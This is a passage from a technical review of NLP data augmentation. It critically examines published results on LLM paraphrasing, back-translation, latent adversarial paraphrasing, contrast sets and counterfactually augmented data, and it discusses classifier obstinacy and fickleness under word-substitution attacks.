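According to the title, the older methods succeed because they preserve the structure of each class, but none of the properties in the correlation analysis measures that structure. Inoshita argues that generated text often belongs to the wrong class, and supports this with plots in which some of it lies far from the training data. The paper reports no human check of the generated texts' labels. Text can lie far from the training data because its label is wrong or only because it is longer and more formal, and these problems need different fixes.

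Part of the improvement over no augmentation probably comes from extra training rather than the added text. Every run made three passes over its data, so runs with twice the data made about 940 updates to the classifier, compared with about 470 for the baseline. AEDA raised the score on 13 emotions from 0.460 to 0.596 by adding punctuation, which is hard to explain except by the extra training. A baseline with six passes would have settled the question. EmbSMOTE's success also suggests that extra training helped, since the method adds no new text. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' image experiments, altering each picture once and training on the altered set almost never helped, and they concluded that augmentation works only when it increases the number of different examples. But they kept the number of training steps fixed, so augmentation did not bring extra training as it did here.

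This objection does not affect the comparison between EmbSMOTE and the language-model methods, which had the same amount of training. The statistics for that comparison are fairly solid, although the paper contradicts itself about them. Its review of earlier benchmarks describes tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, but in the results section Inoshita reports applying none across datasets. The paper makes 76 comparisons with EmbSMOTE, so about four would look significant by chance if no method differed from it. A strict correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0007 (0.05 divided by 76). At least 13 of the 24 significant losses by the six established language-model methods remain significant at that threshold. The highlighted gap of 0.063 does not, because its p-value is 0.009.

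The correlation with vocabulary breadth is weaker evidence. Its combined p-value of 0.018 would rise to 0.09 after the same correction for the five properties tested. Language models also wrote longer texts than the originals on all the emotion datasets, which by itself lowers the type-token ratio.

The generators are the biggest limit on the conclusion. All the main results come from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When Inoshita replaced it with Qwen3, a newer model of the same size, CIEGAD's score on 28 emotions rose from 0.229 to 0.281, which is not significantly different from EmbSMOTE's 0.292. On 13 emotions it rose from 0.521 to 0.545 but stayed clearly behind EmbSMOTE. Switching from one small model to another therefore closed about four fifths of the 28-emotion gap that the paper highlights, although the paper concludes that the quality of the language model is not the bottleneck.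 Models at the end of 2026 are far stronger than either, so the benchmark provides little evidence about them.

The paper describes one method, AugGPT, as paraphrasing each example, but the prompt printed in the paper contains a few examples and an instruction to write a new sentence that belongs to the same category and differs from them. Poor results from that prompt are therefore not evidence against faithful paraphrases.

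### Training a paraphraser for variety

The strongest published case for variety comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to paraphrase, then trained it again to prefer unusual paraphrases. For each sentence, they took five paraphrases and compared their embeddings with the original's. The farthest became the preferred answer and the nearest the rejected one. The second round of training minimises

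−log σ(β × (a − b))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The value a is the logarithm of how much more probable the preferred paraphrase has become since the start of this round, and b is the same for the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred paraphrase gains on the rejected one.

This preference could also reward drift in meaning. Wang and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people to check the paraphrases, and it rated 97% of them as similar in meaning to the original and true to the label.

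Accuracy rose by a reported average of 10.52% on 12 datasets with 1,200 examples each. This is an average of relative gains, and the average gain in percentage points is about 6.0. The figures contradict Inoshita's suggestion that the result reflects noise on easy tasks where accuracy is already near its maximum. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 59.8% on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, and from 74.1% to 90.7% on a set of medical symptoms. It rose by only 0.05 points on a task that started at 95.75%.

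However, much of the gain came with any kind of extra text. EDA raised average accuracy by about 3.9 points, and simulated scanning errors also helped. The paper reports a lead of 3.76 percentage points in relative gain over the best rival, based on an average gain of 6.76% for the rival. But the rival's printed accuracies give an average gain of 8.2%, which reduces the lead to about 2.3 points of relative gain, or 1.4 points of accuracy.

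The method also scores each training example by how much it seems to matter to the classifier, drops the least important examples and rewrites only the most important. Wang and colleagues removed these steps one at a time, and the next table gives their average results for two other models, GPT-2 and T5, on three datasets.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original examples | 67.0% |
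| Random examples rewritten for variety | 67.3% |
| Selected examples, no rewrites | 69.1% |
| Selected examples with ordinary paraphrases | 70.8% |
| Selected examples with paraphrases chosen for variety | 71.7% |

Training and choosing paraphrases for variety added 0.9 points, while selecting which examples to rewrite added 4.4 points over random selection. Variety accounts for a small part of the main reported gain.

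### Asking for variety in the prompt

A researcher can also ask for variety without training the paraphraser. In *Effects of Diversity Incentives on Sample Diversity and Downstream Model Performance*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) adopted methods that researchers had used to get more varied sentences from crowd workers. They expected these methods to stop language models from repeatedly producing the same few paraphrases.

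Wang and colleagues compared their method with three of these incentives, called chain, hint and taboo. All three raised average accuracy compared with training on the original data. Chain had the best average ranking across five measures of diversity, followed by hint and then taboo, but taboo raised accuracy the most and chain the least. The differences are small, and the three sets of paraphrases may have differed in fidelity, but the comparison doesn't support choosing an incentive by how much variety it produces.

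### Varying diversity under control

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, directly varied the diversity of generated data for two tasks. For answering questions about a long text, they reduced diversity by replacing some of the generated question–answer pairs with several rewordings of a single question. For completing five-sentence stories, they changed the number of topics they gave the generator. Each task had seven levels of diversity. They then trained models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured the loss (lower is better) on human-written test data.

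Loss generally fell as diversity rose. But models trained on the same number of human-written examples always did better, even when the generated stories were more varied than the human ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shift in distribution, which is probably the right explanation for the stories. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, was between 2.45 and 3.02 for the generated stories and about 0.01 or less for the questions. The shift does not seem to cancel every benefit of variety, though, because loss in the story task fell as the divergence rose across that range.

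These comparisons replace human text with generated text rather than augmenting it. In the experiment closest to augmentation, Zhu and colleagues started with about 2,000 human-written examples and kept adding generated ones. For questions, this improved the models, and the less diverse data helped more, particularly for the model with 1 billion parameters, though that model got worse again once about 80% of its data was generated. For stories, each further addition tended to make the models worse, although the early additions made the data more varied.

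The effect of diversity also depended on model size. In a further test on questions, the smallest model got worse as diversity increased. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it already struggled with the long texts and that varied questions made them harder to fit. They advise using moderately diverse data from much the same distribution as the real data, which is consistent with these results. But test loss on human text also rises when a model learns a different style, so a higher loss does not always mean worse answers.

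### Five rare emotions

The emotion experiments in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* include plain copies as a control, which many augmentation papers lack. The experiments added text only for the five rarest of 27 emotions (grief, pride, relief, nervousness and embarrassment), which had 75 to 291 examples each. The table shows average F1 for those five classes with two classifiers. A vocabulary difference of 1 would mean no shared words.

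| Added text | Similarity to original (cosine) | Difference in vocabulary | DistilBERT F1 | LaBSE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.174 | 0.211 |
| Copies, larger set | 1 | 0 | 0.307 | 0.327 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4, one at a time | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| New sentences by GPT-3.5, from five examples | – | – | 0.309 | 0.326 |
| Back-translation by DeepL | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.387 | 0.377 |
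| Back-translation by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.313 | 0.309 |

GPT-4's paraphrases helped DistilBERT no more than copies did, so most of the improvement from paraphrasing seems to come from training on the rare classes more often. Back-translation by DeepL did clearly better while changing fewer words than the paraphrases, which suggests that high fidelity with moderate variation works well. One set of GPT-3.5 paraphrases also did well, giving LaBSE its best score, 0.388.

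DeepL's advantage may be partly due to a larger number of copies. The researchers translated through ten languages and pooled the results, while the larger set of copies used five samples of each example. Raising the number of copies from three to five increased DistilBERT's score from 0.229 to 0.307, so ten copies might have increased it further. The paper gives one score for each setup and no spread over repeated runs, so small differences are unreliable.

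GPT-4 Turbo's result is the oddest. Its cosine of 0.15 suggests that its back-translations had little to do with their originals, or that the researchers compared the wrong pairs. If the score is right, text that lost most of its meaning was as useful as exact copies, perhaps because it still expressed the right emotion. The paper does not examine this, and a score this low contradicts its conclusion that all methods produced semantically similar text.

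### Labels on single words

In the experiments so far, each rewrite has at most one label or answer. Tasks that label each word are much more sensitive to changes in the text. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) studies two such tasks in the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe. One is named entity recognition, which finds dates and the names of people, places and organisations. The other is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

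They made augmented text by back-translation through English and by asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for new sentences with labels. After back-translation, they copied labels across by position, so that the third word of the new sentence got the label of the third word of the old one. This can put labels on the wrong words when the word order changes, even if the meaning stays the same. In an invented English example, "Yesterday Ada visited Lagos" comes back as "Ada visited Lagos yesterday". Every label is then wrong, with "Ada" labelled as a date, "visited" as a person, "Lagos" as an ordinary word and "yesterday" as a place.

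| Change from baseline, in points | Generated sentences | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa, named entities | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Hausa, parts of speech | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Fongbe, named entities | −1.81 | +0.01 |
| Fongbe, parts of speech | +0.33 | −0.35 |

Only the loss of 1.81 points is clear. Adjovi and colleagues treat differences above 0.3 points as unlikely to be chance, but they ran each condition with only two random seeds. For Hausa named entities, scores changed by up to 0.24 points even though each method added only two sentences to the existing 5,716.

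A check of 50 generated Fongbe sentences for each task explains the loss. About 30% of the named-entity sentences had inconsistently marked name boundaries, and about 60% had missing or misplaced tone marks on names. Tone marks were wrong nearly as often in the part-of-speech sentences, but more than 80% of the tags were plausible, because a misspelled noun is usually still a noun. Adjovi and colleagues describe this as the same generated data helping one task and hurting another, but the two sets came from separate prompts. The finding is therefore that one generator labelled parts of speech much better than names.

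### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tried to get the benefit of difficult paraphrases without writing any. They started with 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases, and compared the vectors a Llama 2 model computes internally for the original request and for the paraphrase that got the worst answer. Answer quality tended to drop more when the two were farther apart, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

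Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, therefore adds a shift δ to the numbers inside the model. Training alternates between two steps. In the first step, the model stays fixed and the shift grows as large as possible within a limit:

maximise |δ| subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

J(δ) is the model's loss on a good reference answer with the shift applied, and J(0) is the loss without it. If J(0) is 1.20 and ε is 0.05, the shifted loss must stay between 1.15 and 1.25. A penalty enforces the limit, and its weight rises whenever the loss goes too high. In the second step, the shift stays fixed and the model learns to give the reference answer despite it. Training also includes ordinary examples.

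The limit on the loss is meant to preserve meaning. Fu and Barez reason that a real paraphrase seldom makes the right answer much less probable. This is a weak guarantee, since no one can read the shifted input and it need not correspond to any sentence. The limit also seems to exclude the most important cases, because it would reject a shift corresponding to a faithful paraphrase that does make the right answer much less probable.

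In the test, GPT-4o-mini judges each model's answers against GPT-4's. The table gives each model's win percentage, either averaged over all versions of a request or counting only the worst version.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, worst | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.39 | 1.44 | 12.62 | 0.01 |
| With 10,000 added paraphrases | 13.75 | 1.77 | 12.38 | 1.64 |
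| Rewarding the same answer to paraphrases | 11.64 | 3.09 | 10.50 | 1.00 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 15.48 | 1.99 | 14.05 | 1.59 |

The abstract reports gains of 0.5 to 4 points in worst-case performance, the largest for Llama 2 13B on only 40 requests. For Llama 3, rewarding consistent answers gave better worst-case performance but lowered the average by almost 4 points. Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing maintained the average, which is its main advantage over training on written paraphrases.

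The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives Llama 3 with this method a worst-case score of 4.98 and an average of 17.94, compared with 1.99 and 15.48 above. That unexplained difference is larger than the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. In that table, removing the meaning constraint lowered the worst-case score to 1.56, so the constraint seems to help. Fu and Barez found their largest improvement after a further round of training on human preferences, which raised the average from 24.61 to 31.53 but the worst case only from 4.83 to 5.12.

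### Data size, class balance and task

Generated text is most likely to be worth its cost when there is very little real data. Inoshita cites a comparison by Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, which tested six datasets with three classifiers and found that language models beat older methods only when starting examples were extremely few. In Inoshita's own test on 13 emotions, the ranking of methods changed in a similar way.

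| Training examples | EmbSMOTE | CIEGAD | Paraphrases by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.200 | 0.134 |
| 2,000 | 0.394 | 0.380 | 0.262 |
| 5,000 | 0.597 | 0.521 | 0.560 |

CIEGAD's leads at 500 and 1,000 examples are smaller than the spread between random seeds. A macro F1 below 0.1 also means that the classifier had learned almost nothing, as three passes over so little data give it fewer than 200 updates. Only EmbSMOTE's lead at 5,000 examples is clear, so the point where the order changes could be far from 2,000.

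When classes are imbalanced, repeating real examples is a strong first choice and takes very little effort, provided that the rare classes have enough examples to repeat. Repetition improved results a good deal on the five rare emotions with 75 to 291 examples. In Inoshita's data with 28 emotions, where the smallest classes had as few as three examples, the four older methods scored zero on six classes with every seed. CIEGAD and another generative method sometimes scored between 0.07 and 0.33 on one or more of those classes. When a class has so few examples, only new text can show the classifier anything different. On balanced data with several thousand examples, the choice of method made almost no difference.

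The task determines which errors in the augmented text matter. A sentiment label can stay correct even when a paraphrase changes the meaning considerably, so varied paraphrases carry little risk. A paraphrased question must still have the same answer, and labels for names must still mark exactly where each name begins and ends, so researchers should check the labels for these tasks before training. For any task, the fairest baseline is to train on the same quantity of plain copies for the same number of updates, which tests whether the variation in the paraphrases improves the model.

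## Experiments with text whose meaning is changed on purpose

Training on faithful rewrites teaches a model to give the same answer when only the wording changes. A model can learn this too broadly and keep its answer even when a small edit changes the correct one. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call this error obstinacy. Ordinary adversarial text exposes the opposite error, which they call fickleness.

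One of their examples shows both errors in a BERT classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates. The second question is "What's the main difference between digital and analog?", and the attacks edit only the first.

| First question | Correct answer | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" | duplicate | duplicate (92.2% confident) |
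| The same, with "digitized" for "digital" | duplicate | not duplicate (92.3%) |
| The same, with "sameness" for "difference" | not duplicate | duplicate (97.6%) |

The second row shows fickleness, and the third shows obstinacy. After "sameness" reversed the question's meaning, the classifier was even more confident that the two questions were duplicates.

### The argument from images

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training against fickleness can cause obstinacy. The film review from the first section illustrates the reasoning. Changing "gladly" to "never" replaces one word and reverses the label, while the faithful paraphrase replaces 11 of the 13 words and keeps it. If we train a classifier to give the same answer whenever the number of changed words is within a set limit, that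 limit must be at least 11 to cover the paraphrase. But any limit above zero also trains the classifier to call the "never" version positive.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of distance, which would avoid the problem, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, texts with the same correct label would always be closer to each other than to texts with a different label, so we could label any new text by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

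The argument applies to any measure of distance, but the experiments used images of handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. When changing a few pixels led people to see a new digit, an ordinary classifier agreed with them 80% of the time. Five classifiers hardened against small changes agreed only 27% to 58% of the time.

Another classifier was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered 50 images by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with people on 12% of them. The proof is correct, but it covers only agreement with the original labels, which people no longer considered right for most of the altered images.

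### The test on text

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in BERT and RoBERTa, using duplicate questions and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other. They trained the models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words in training examples with supposed synonyms. Their fickleness attack works much like TextFooler and can change any number of words. Their obstinacy attack replaces one word with its opposite from WordNet. They used it only on pairs where this was likely to change the correct answer, which excluded question pairs that were not duplicates to begin with.

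The table gives attack success rates. "Balanced" is a method they propose, described below.

| Model and task | Synonyms: ordinary training | SAFER | Balanced | Opposites: ordinary training | SAFER | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6% | 10.6% | 25.7% | 57.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 67.2% | 33.0% |
| BERT, duplicate questions | 21.2% | 4.8% | 15.7% | 44.9% | 50.1% | 16.2% |
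| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% | 13.0% |

SAFER made every model much less fickle but 5 to 11 points more obstinate. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than 2 points, so testing only on that text would not have revealed the increase in obstinacy.

The trade-off can be avoided. The paper also tested A2T, which trains on generated adversarial text. For BERT on MNLI, A2T cut the success rate of synonym attacks to 21.7% and left the rate for attacks using opposites almost unchanged at 56.5%. On duplicate questions, it also made BERT less obstinate, lowering the success rate of attacks using opposites from 44.9% to 36.3%. When the attack added or removed a negation instead of using opposites, SAFER increased obstinacy on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on MNLI.

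SAFER's replacement words may account for part of the harm. Chen and colleagues describe them as neighbours in the GloVe word embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Opposites can pass such a filter unless the embeddings are counter-fitted, so the training may have included some opposites with the original label.

Nobody checked how many of the opposites in the attack changed the correct answer. In an example from the paper, a sentence says that the weather is great and that "we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the sentence recommends outdoor activities. A model that keeps its answer there is right but would still count as obstinate, so the obstinacy rates are probably somewhat too high. This matters less for comparing training methods, since all the models faced the same kind of attack.

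### Training on both kinds of edit

The balanced method adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each training text x, it makes a version s with synonyms and a version o with an opposite. With d as the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation, the penalty is proportional to

max(0, d(x, s) + 1 − d(x, o))

Distances run from 0 to 1. If the synonym version, s, is 0.1 from the original and the opposite, o, is 0.2 from it, the penalty is 0.9. Moving s to 0.05 and o to 0.8 reduces the penalty to 0.25. Training therefore pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the opposite away. This is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing similar and dissimilar examples.

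The balanced models resisted both attacks better than ordinary models, with almost no loss of accuracy, but they were much more fickle than SAFER models. Their training used antonyms from WordNet, as did the antonym attack, so they may have learned to react to WordNet antonyms in particular. Testing them on text with changed numbers or names would show whether they had learned more than that.

### Contrast sets

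People can also write the meaning-changing edits by hand. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct label. The experts work without consulting a model so that their edits don't target one model's quirks.

The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The table shows five of the ten datasets. The last one tests a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure.

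| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| What a phrase such as "with…" attaches to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on film reviews that colleagues had edited, they scored 93.9%, compared with 94.3% on the originals. On three other tasks, their scores fell by 1 to 7 points.

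Consistency can distinguish a failure to change the answer after an edit from ordinary mistakes. If errors on the original and edited film reviews were independent, consistency would be about 79% (0.938 × 0.842), close to the actual figure. For the parser, the same calculation gives 30%, far above the actual 17.3%. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser picks an attachment from the words "demanded talks with" and almost never changes it based on the rest of the phrase.

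Contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't prove that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. They also take time to create, with most datasets needing one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Training data can also include this kind of edit. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

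The aim is to stop a classifier from relying on words that merely accompany a label. The word "horror" is more common in negative reviews, but a worker who rewrites a negative review of a horror film to make it positive leaves the word in. "Horror" then appears equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either.

A simple word-counting classifier, trained on 1,707 original reviews, classified 80.0% of original reviews correctly but only 51.0% of revised ones, which is no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on revisions. Training BERT on originals and revisions together raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 95.1%, compared with 86.1% when it was trained on the same number of reviews, all originals. Some of that gain may come from learning the workers' style, since another BERT classifier could tell revised reviews from originals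 77.3% of the time.

Text from other sources is a better test. Training on the combined data instead of the same quantity of originals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, the combined data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Polyjuice

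Workers took about five minutes to revise a film review. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) used a program to write the edits, so people only had to label them. The program is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences. A user can ask for a type of change, such as a negation or a different quantity, and mark where it should go. For example, the program can change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

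The program does not aim for a particular label, and 40% to 63% of its outputs, depending on the task, kept the original label. Wu and colleagues removed these outputs, and the rest formed contrast sets that lowered the accuracy of existing classifiers by 9 to 19 points, much as expert-written sets do.

The researchers compared training on Polyjuice's output with training on the same number of extra ordinary examples. Sentiment accuracy rose by 1.8 and 1.6 points on two collections of Twitter posts and hardly changed on most reviews. In a pilot on the two sentence-pair tasks, randomly chosen edits seemed no better than ordinary examples. The researchers therefore directed the program to edit patterns they thought mattered, such as prepositions, for example by changing "beneath him" to "next to him". These edits produced gains of 1.5 to 3 points on several difficult test sets but none on ordinary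 MNLI pairs.

### Studies that found little gain

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected alongside the reviews. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and revised pairs, on the 1,700 original pairs alone, or on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On MNLI, a dataset that none of the training pairs came from, the model trained with revised pairs scored higher than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no higher than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

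Huang and colleagues suggest that minimal edits add too little variety. The data with revisions contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. On a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, a model trained on the data with revisions did worse than one trained on only the 1,700 originals. They suspect that workers often used negation to create contradictions, and that the model therefore learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

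*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers a more specific explanation. If workers always change the verb, as in "eating" to "drinking", a model learns to base its answer on verbs. It may then miss a change from "two children" to "three children" that a model trained on ordinary data could have detected. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than no augmentation.

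They tested this by training RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The table shows accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on examples with that type of edit and lowered it on examples with other types. The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no questions, where training on examples with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types tested. Joshi and He also found that including more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI when the amount of data was fixed.

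That suggests asking for more varied edits rather than the smallest possible ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals (2022)* supports this for sentiment. Its generator makes looser edits than crowd workers did, and training on its output worked better than training on Kaushik and colleagues' revisions in most tests on other kinds of text.

### Newer models

BERT and the base version of RoBERTa usually have between 100 and 130 million parameters, and newer results suggest that larger models are better at detecting differences in meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) studied rare constructions that link two contrasting items. To take an invented example, "He can't run a mile, let alone a marathon" makes sense, but swapping the two distances makes it absurd. Models above about 400 million parameters mostly interpreted such constructions correctly, while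 smaller ones failed completely even though they had learned the grammatical form.

The obstinacy rates from 2022 are a poor guide to current models, which are thousands of times larger. But the errors may not have disappeared. Some of the judge models in Aksoy and colleagues' 2026 study barely reacted to a negated sentence in a long passage.

Examining a model's internal representations does not yet give a reliable test of whether it has registered a change in meaning. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measures how closely the representations of different words vary together while open models with up to about 7 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. For the later layers, these measurements give a ratio of how strongly the answer options relate to each other to how strongly the words within each option do. Edits that changed the meaning shifted this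 ratio more than superficial edits did, but faithful rewrites also shifted it a great deal, sometimes more than the meaning-changing edits.

Eliasof concludes that the comparison does not separate meaning from surface form. This is a reason for caution about any definition that treats meaning as preserved when a model's internal state stays the same, like the one in the 2026 copyright auditing paper described earlier.

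A more tightly controlled test gave the opposite result. It used short puzzles such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" and kept the number of tokens constant. Changing "left of" to "right of" altered a related measure more than renaming the two people did. However, the test used only 30 puzzles for one model and 20 for the other. The measure also compares the correct option with the wrong one, so it can change simply because the two have swapped.

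### Labels for changed text

A deliberate change of meaning is useful variation when it affects something the label depends on and the new label is correct. Changing "gladly" to "never" in a film review teaches a sentiment classifier which word matters. Changing the film's title, which should leave the label the same, teaches it to ignore titles. A training set needs both kinds of edit, since a model that sees only label-changing edits could learn that any edit changes the label.

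Changed text has to be labeled again, because the old label may be wrong. Automatically reversing the label is also unreliable, since a large share of Polyjuice outputs kept their original label. When there are more than two labels, ruling out the old one still leaves several to choose from. For example, "The man has no glasses" contradicts a description of a man with glasses. "The man wears glasses" follows from that description, but "The man wears bifocals" may or may not be true. For sentence pairs like these, Kaushik and colleagues had three new workers check each label, settled disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data.

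Wu and colleagues' workers took about 36 seconds to label a generated sentence pair, including the time lost to rejected work, compared with roughly two minutes to write one by hand. At those rates, a thousand pairs would take 10 hours to label or 33 hours to write. If half the generated pairs keep their original label, a contrast set of a thousand pairs with changed labels would need 20 hours of labelling, which is near the low end of what Gardner and colleagues' experts needed to write their contrast sets.
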